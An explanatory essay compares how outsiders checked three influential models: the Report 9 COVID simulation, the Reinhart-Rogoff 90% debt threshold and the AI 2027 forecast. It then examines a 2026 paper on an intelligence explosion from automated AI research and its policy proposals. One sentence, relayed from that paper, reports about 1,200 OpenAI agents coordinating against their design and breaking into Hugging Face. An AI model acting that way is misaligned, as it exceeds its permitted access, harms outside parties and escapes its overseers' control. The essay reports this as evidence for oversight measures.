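Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge academic, ran the new code for CODECHECK, a service he had co-founded to test whether other people can reproduce computational results. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Most of his results differed from the originals by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives harmless reasons for the differences, such as slightly different population data. The new figures were also averages of ten runs. Report 9 had used a single run, even though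 the original program produced somewhat different results each time.

The certificate shows that the program produces roughly the numbers in the report. According to Cambridge's story, Eglen did not review the epidemiology. The code could have passed even if the team had assumed a death rate ten times too high.

A group that included Wouter Edeling of CWI, a Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, tested the assumptions in a study published in February 2021. The program has 940 input parameters. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, the group varied 60 of the most critical ones by up to 20%, then concentrated on the 19 with the most influence. It ran the model thousands of times with different combinations of those 19.

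In one suppression scenario, the predicted deaths varied about three times as much, in relative terms, as the inputs did. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for this scenario. The average across runs was nearly double that, and a few runs produced five or six times as many. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation: how well social distancing worked, how long people took to isolate, and how long they were infected before becoming infectious. Even this range fell short of the deaths Britain recorded, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly.

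This is a serious criticism of anyone who treated 8,700 as a forecast. It is a much weaker criticism of the main finding, that an unchecked epidemic would overwhelm hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues had warned of "very large uncertainties" and varied some inputs, including R0, but a minister reading a table of exact-looking numbers could easily miss how much the other inputs mattered.

Peer review might have produced the same advice to show wider ranges, but too late. If the government had waited three weeks, which would be unusually fast for a review, and nobody had changed their behaviour, daily infections would have grown by a factor of 11 to 18 at the rate SAGE estimated. Releasing the code on the first day would have been a more useful safeguard because it wouldn't have delayed anyone.

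### The 90% debt threshold

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated *Growth in a Time of Debt* as a working paper in January 2010. The *American Economic Review* published it that May in an issue of conference papers, which doesn't go through the journal's usual refereeing. Reinhart and Rogoff grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by the level of government debt. Growth averaged 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90% of a year's national output (GDP), and −0.1% when debt was above 90%.

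Politicians who wanted to reduce deficits found this useful. George Osborne, soon to be Britain's finance minister, referred to the 90% figure in a lecture in February 2010. Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, used it in 2013 to defend spending cuts, and the American congressman Paul Ryan presented it as conclusive evidence in a budget plan. All three would probably have wanted lower deficits anyway. As with Report 9, the research may have done more to strengthen a policy than to cause it.

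Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. In April 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, also as a working paper. The table shows the data behind the group with debt above 90%.

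| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years (%) | Figure Reinhart and Rogoff used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8 | Left out |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6 | Left out |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0 | Left out |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6 | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
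| United States | 4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The seven figures in the last column add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives −0.1. The correction then goes as follows.

1. **The spreadsheet error.** A formula that should have averaged 20 rows covered only 15, so it missed the first five countries in the alphabet. Of these, only Belgium affects the group at this stage. Including it raises the average to 0.3%.
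2. **The missing years.** The spreadsheet left out the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand therefore had one year above 90%, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (mistyped as 7.9%). With all five of its years, its average is 2.6%. Restoring the missing years for all three countries raises the group's average to 1.9%.
3. **The weighting.** Reinhart and Rogoff gave every country equal weight, so New Zealand's single bad year counted as much as Britain's 19. Herndon and colleagues weighted every year equally. Across the 110 years in the table, growth then averages 2.2%.

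The spreadsheet error, which became famous because it was embarrassing, accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. The missing years matter much more, mainly because of New Zealand. Once those years are restored, the weighting makes little difference. Both weighting methods are defensible, since weighting countries equally stops Belgium and Greece from dominating the average and weighting years equally stops one freak year from doing so.

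After correction, growth in the group just below 90% averaged 3.2%. Countries with more debt still grew about one percentage point more slowly, but growth did not drop suddenly at 90%. The threshold politicians quoted had come largely from omitting a few rows.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error within days. They denied choosing the years selectively, saying they had not yet obtained or checked the missing data when they wrote the paper. They also defended their weighting. Their best point was that they had reported medians as well as averages, and median growth had been only about one point lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, close to the corrected result. Their longer 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart had found a gap of 1.2 points.

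This is a good defence of the claim that high debt and slower growth tend to go together, but a weaker defence of how politicians used the paper. If growth only declines gradually as debt rises, there is little reason to base a budget on keeping debt below 90% of GDP. The correlation also doesn't show that debt causes slow growth, because a recession reduces tax revenue and output and so can raise the ratio of debt to GDP by itself. Arindrajit Dube, a colleague of Ash and Pollin, found that high debt was more closely related to growth in the preceding years than in the following ones, which suggests that at least part of the correlation comes from slow growth raising the debt ratio.

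Peer review probably wouldn't have caught the faulty formula, because referees seldom opened authors' spreadsheets. But a referee could have asked which countries were in the top group and how many years of data each contributed. A short table answering that would have shown that New Zealand's figure of −7.9 came from a single year.

### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* on its own website in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Most of it is a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon become much more capable than people. The story has two endings, and in one AI kills nearly everyone. Several technical supplements explain the forecasts behind the story.

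The supplement on timelines estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI system that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The first method measures tasks by how long they take humans. It extends the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. The second method estimates when AI will reach top scores on a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. Because the inputs are uncertain, a program draws values for them at random many times and produces a range of dates. The median dates ranged from 2027 into the early 2030s, depending on the method and the forecaster.

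J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, Kokotajlo. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The interview shows that the forecast reached a very senior official, but not that it changed any policy.

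The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as "titotal", in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concentrated on the assumption that progress might be "superexponential", with each doubling of task length taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

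With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI would be able to complete tasks of any length within 45 months, whatever task length it started from. Suppose a superhuman coder needs to handle tasks that take a person a month, or about 10,000 minutes of work. AI would reach that level in about 28 months if it started from 15-minute tasks, and in 36 months if it started from 15-second tasks. With a constant doubling time, the weaker start would add about 27 months instead of eight. The forecasters' choice of curve therefore largely determines the forecast, and evidence about what AI can do today has little effect on it.

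The critic also objected that a graph the authors had shared publicly did not match the curves their program produced. This is a fair complaint, since far more people look at a graph than run the code.

Lifland replied in detail, accepted some of the errors and revised the supplement. He and his colleagues still thought superexponential growth was plausible. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the trend has to curve upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. That supports the general shape, but not the choice of 10% rather than 3% for how much less time each doubling takes than the last, or the assumption that the curve begins now.

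In December 2025 the group, called the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one had, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Kokotajlo's own median had once been 2027, and although he moved it to 2028 shortly before *AI 2027* came out, the story described the year he thought most likely.

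In February 2026, the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. In "AI 2027", the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. This is a much better record than most critics would have expected of such an extreme forecast, though the forecasters graded their own work and 2025 was the easiest year to predict. The 2025 results also don't test the part of the story that matters most to governments, which is what happens after AI takes over AI research.

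### When rerunning a model can replace refereeing

The table compares how outsiders checked the three models.

| | *Report 9* | *Growth in a Time of Debt* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders rerun it? | Yes, about seven weeks after publication, with rewritten code | Only once the authors shared their spreadsheet | Yes, the authors released their code |
| When did somebody publish a serious problem? | After 11 months | After more than three years | After less than three months |
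| What was the problem? | Results far more uncertain than they looked | Missing data and a faulty formula | A growth curve that largely fixed the answer |
| What survived? | The warning about hospitals | A weaker link between debt and growth | Most of the story, on a later schedule |
| Would referees have helped? | A little, but too late | Probably, by asking for the data on each country | Possibly, but after Vance had read it |

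The problem surfaced fastest where the authors had shared the most, though with only three cases the pattern may be partly luck. Sharing also made the work easier to check, since Herndon needed only the spreadsheet and no special authority or funding.

Rerunning a model still doesn't fully replace refereeing. It catches calculation mistakes well, but it can't detect a bad assumption unless somebody changes the assumption and looks at the result, as Edeling's group did. Rebuilding a model from its written description is a harder test, because the second team won't copy the first team's programming mistakes. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (Chattoe-Brown, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) uses a COVID-19 simulation as a case study in checking policy models by reproducing them.

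Finding mistakes in an unrefereed model also depends on someone wanting to look for them. All three models were famous, and many people had reasons to look. A referee's report at least goes to someone who has to respond to it. In each of these cases, politicians or officials had used or read the work before the correction appeared, and no procedure ensured that they would hear about the correction.

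Most AI regulation preprints contain no model to rerun. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that governments consider licences, but it doesn't calculate how many companies would need one, how much delay licensing would cause or how much risk it would remove. Critics therefore can't find a calculation error like the omission of Belgium. They can only offer counterarguments, as Jeremy Howard did, and the authors can reasonably disagree with those indefinitely.

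Some claims in these papers could be turned into small models. A proposal for a compute threshold could include a spreadsheet that estimates how many developers it would cover each year under different assumptions about prices and algorithms. The estimates might be poor, but a civil servant could change an assumption and see whether the recommendation still made sense. This is especially useful for round numbers. The 90% debt threshold and the 10^26 compute threshold both gave officials a definite point at which to act. Reinhart and Rogoff based theirs on data that a student could check, whereas Anderljung and colleagues offered theirs only as an example.

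A simulation can also make a weak argument look stronger. *AI 2027* would probably have persuaded fewer people as a story alone, and its critics would have had much less to correct. For a paper meant to influence law, the extra persuasiveness seems acceptable if the paper is published with its code and states which assumptions would reverse its recommendation. Readers can check the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, which also relies on forecasts of automated AI research, in the same way wherever it gives its calculations.

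## The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes enough of its arithmetic for a reader to rerun it. The paper came out on 28 September 2026 with 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It is about 14 pages long, much shorter than the coalition reports.

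The paper defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. It focuses on software, meaning better algorithms, data and code. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

### How AI research would speed itself up

The argument has four steps:

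1. AI systems do a growing share of the research at an AI company.
2. The company runs many copies at once, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers.
3. This workforce builds systems that are more capable or cheaper to run.
4. The better systems do the next round of research faster, and so on.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI research workforce in a supplement. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

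The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers. But even 1% of 20 million would be 200,000 researchers, so the conclusion that copies could greatly outnumber staff is fairly safe if AI reaches that level at all.

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. To compare the two effects, the authors borrow a formula from the economics of innovation,

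d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra labour helps more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β, called *r*, decides what happens. Above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and below 1 progress gradually fades.

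Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

The table applies the same formula to other values of *r*, with β fixed at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

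| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | Never, because progress slows down |
| 1.0 | 100% | Never, because the pace stays the same |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.39, the paper's average | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months |

The first row is a realistic possibility. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values that would mean no explosion. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial in their main text but put these intervals in an endnote. They also explain that the estimates probably overstate *r* because they come from years when computing power was growing fast, but may understate it because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's main training run.

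As in *AI 2027*, the shrinking doubling times imply infinite progress within a finite period. Here, progress would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. The paper acknowledges that its formula breaks down at that point. The formula may break down earlier, because the ninth doubling, the last in the calculation, would take about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more.

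Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't become infinite in a finite time if every generation of AI takes equally long to build, however big the improvements are. Infinite progress in a finite time would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. Companies could shorten it by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go.

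### Hardware and other limits

Computing power is probably the most serious obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can sometimes predict a large model's results from very small ones, but some methods only help at scale.

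Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, were more optimistic in a 2025 report for Forethought. They argued that more efficient algorithms had reduced the compute needed for experiments and could continue to do so. The 2026 paper concedes in an endnote that such savings don't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, where better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

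On tasks that AI can't do, Chan and colleagues rely on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an economic model where growth can become explosive if automation advances fast enough. But that case includes progress in hardware as well as software, and in one of the model's feedback loops, a richer economy pays for more research. The model therefore supports an explosion in software alone only indirectly, as Chan and colleagues admit. They also lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

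Data may also run short. According to a forecast the paper cites, the supply of internet text won't support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can practise on problems with checkable answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, while biology research often has to wait for laboratory results.

The paper describes an intelligence explosion as possible and consistent with the evidence, but doesn't give a probability. The abstract makes a stronger claim about the first step, saying that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years".

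The paper's mid-2028 date for automating months-long projects is based partly on a trend measured by METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR found that one Anthropic model could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Six more doublings would give about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by the end of 2027, so the mid-2028 date allows for some slowdown. But the 16-hour result was already near the limit of what METR could measure, so the extrapolation starts where the measurements are least reliable.

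### Company figures and outside evidence

The most striking figures in the paper come from the companies:

- Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.
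- OpenAI and Google state that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, but the statements quoted in the paper contain no percentages.

No outside auditor appears to have checked the 26% figure. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to rate the work. The figure could be accurate, but a different definition of "high-level supervision" might change it a lot. The abstract's claim that AI writes most of the code at "the companies that build them" is also broader than the numbers support, since the only percentage for code is Anthropic's.

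To show that AI companies are trying to automate their research, the paper cites writing by two of its own authors, Clark and Pachocki. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report behind the 80% figure, and Pachocki wrote an essay. Both are well placed to know, but they are also describing the work of their own companies.

Even an accurate measure of productivity can support very different forecasts of how much faster AI will improve. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a 40-fold speed-up in researchers' work would do far more than double progress. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold.

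The best outside check is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the elasticities along each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% better AI produced 0.8% more research, and 1% more research produced 0.9% better AI (both numbers are invented), the product would be 0.72. An initial gain of 1% would then lead to a further 0.72%, then 0.52%, with later gains shrinking toward zero. If the product were above 1, the gains would grow with each round.

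Cunningham and colleagues find in a rough calculation that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues cite a July version of this work and write that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". Both groups agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but "approaching" suggests that AI is close to it, which doesn't follow from the loops getting stronger. An endnote describes self-sustaining acceleration as necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

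Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will improve at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. The companies' internal figures could then rise sharply while the effect on everyone else stayed small.

This literature comes from a small group. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of *r*, the analysis of computing power and the Cunningham paper, so these aren't three independent confirmations. He and Cunningham also warned, in a post for METR (2026), that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which is a problem for any law meant to take effect when such self-improvement starts.

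According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some researchers see the start of a feedback loop now, while others compare AI tools to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people faster without replacing them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical than company staff, who may know more about their own systems or have more reason to believe in them. Most interviewees favoured transparency measures.

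### What the authors want governments to do

Chan and colleagues name three dangers. First, AI could create threats faster than society can respond. A virus spreads by itself, for example, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Second, people could lose control of research they no longer understand. As an example, the paper describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated and broke into the company Hugging Face. Third, a company or state with a small lead could turn that lead into overwhelming power.

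**Visibility.** The paper recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. It also recommends asking how AI is used in important research decisions and whether there have been incidents. According to the paper, existing reporting rules either cover internal use inadequately or don't specify what to measure.

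A further-reaching proposal would embed accredited private auditors or government evaluators in a company to examine its systems before it used them for research. An auditor who tests only released products could miss months of internal use. The paper compares this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power plants. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let independent evaluators analyse their models.

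**Means to steer and constrain.** The options include safety requirements for continued development, ways to pause particular workloads in data centres, isolated networks for risky research, and tools to verify international agreements. According to the paper, countries should also consider how they would deter one another from a sudden scale-up. It warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

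The most novel option is to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this a "speed limit". The paper proposes no number. Suppose a regulator allowed software quality to double at most once every 4.5 months, about the current pace. In the paper's model, the second doubling after full automation would take about 3.4 months, so a company would have to wait about another month before using the improved system.

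To enforce this, the regulator would need to measure software quality. Chan and colleagues write in their supplement that it is "frustratingly" unclear how to combine efficiency and capability in one measure. A company could double its efficiency without gaining a new ability, or gain a dangerous ability with little change in efficiency. Until somebody solves this, a limit on something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company gives to automated research, might be more workable but less closely related to the danger.

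To prepare for an intelligence explosion, governments should write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. They should also fund medical defences and give citizens tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Many of these measures would be useful even without an explosion.

The evidence best supports visibility. Companies hold much of the data that would narrow the estimated range for *r*, so the uncertainty is a reason to require reporting. The case for a speed limit depends more on whether an explosion is likely and whether the regulator could recognise one.

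### Signatures, review and the press

On the title page, four of the 22 authors list a company affiliation: Pachocki, Horvitz, Clark, and Anton Korinek, who lists Anthropic after the University of Virginia. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, but *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, cites a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. Including her would make five, a smaller share than in *Frontier AI Regulation*, though they are more senior.

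Stan and the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) report that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. As with *Frontier AI Regulation*, this means their employers did not endorse the paper, but could still have had a say in the text. The signatures also matter largely because of the scientists' jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist is asking for outside control of his own department's work on automated research, which makes a simple charge of self-interest less convincing. But auditing would cost his employer less if the company had already agreed to some of it.

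The acknowledgements thank Ho, Cunningham, Wu, Ryan Greenblatt and many GovAI staff for feedback. Three of the four people named wrote research used in the paper's main argument. Those three could tell whether the paper described their work correctly, but a journal would probably have added a referee who doubted the whole approach. The acknowledgements mention no referees, and neither they nor the endnotes state who wrote which part or whether every author supports every recommendation.

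The paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, a University of Cambridge programme that includes two of the paper's authors. GovAI's page links to the PDF on the programme's site, and arXiv hosts the second version. The paper's calculations may have helped it qualify as research under arXiv's 2025 rule.

Olson (2026) called the paper a "white paper" in the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, while Stan called it a paper, InfoCom a study and HotNews.ro a report. "Study" is the most misleading label, since the paper presents no new data and both of its figures are diagrams. HotNews.ro also pointed out that Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not take part.

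Olson reported the paper's main doubts, including limits on computing power and diminishing returns. He also repeated the warning that a year's worth of advances could happen in only weeks, but did not mention *r* or its range. His readers would learn that the scenario is uncertain, but not that two of the three estimates behind it are compatible with progress slowing down.
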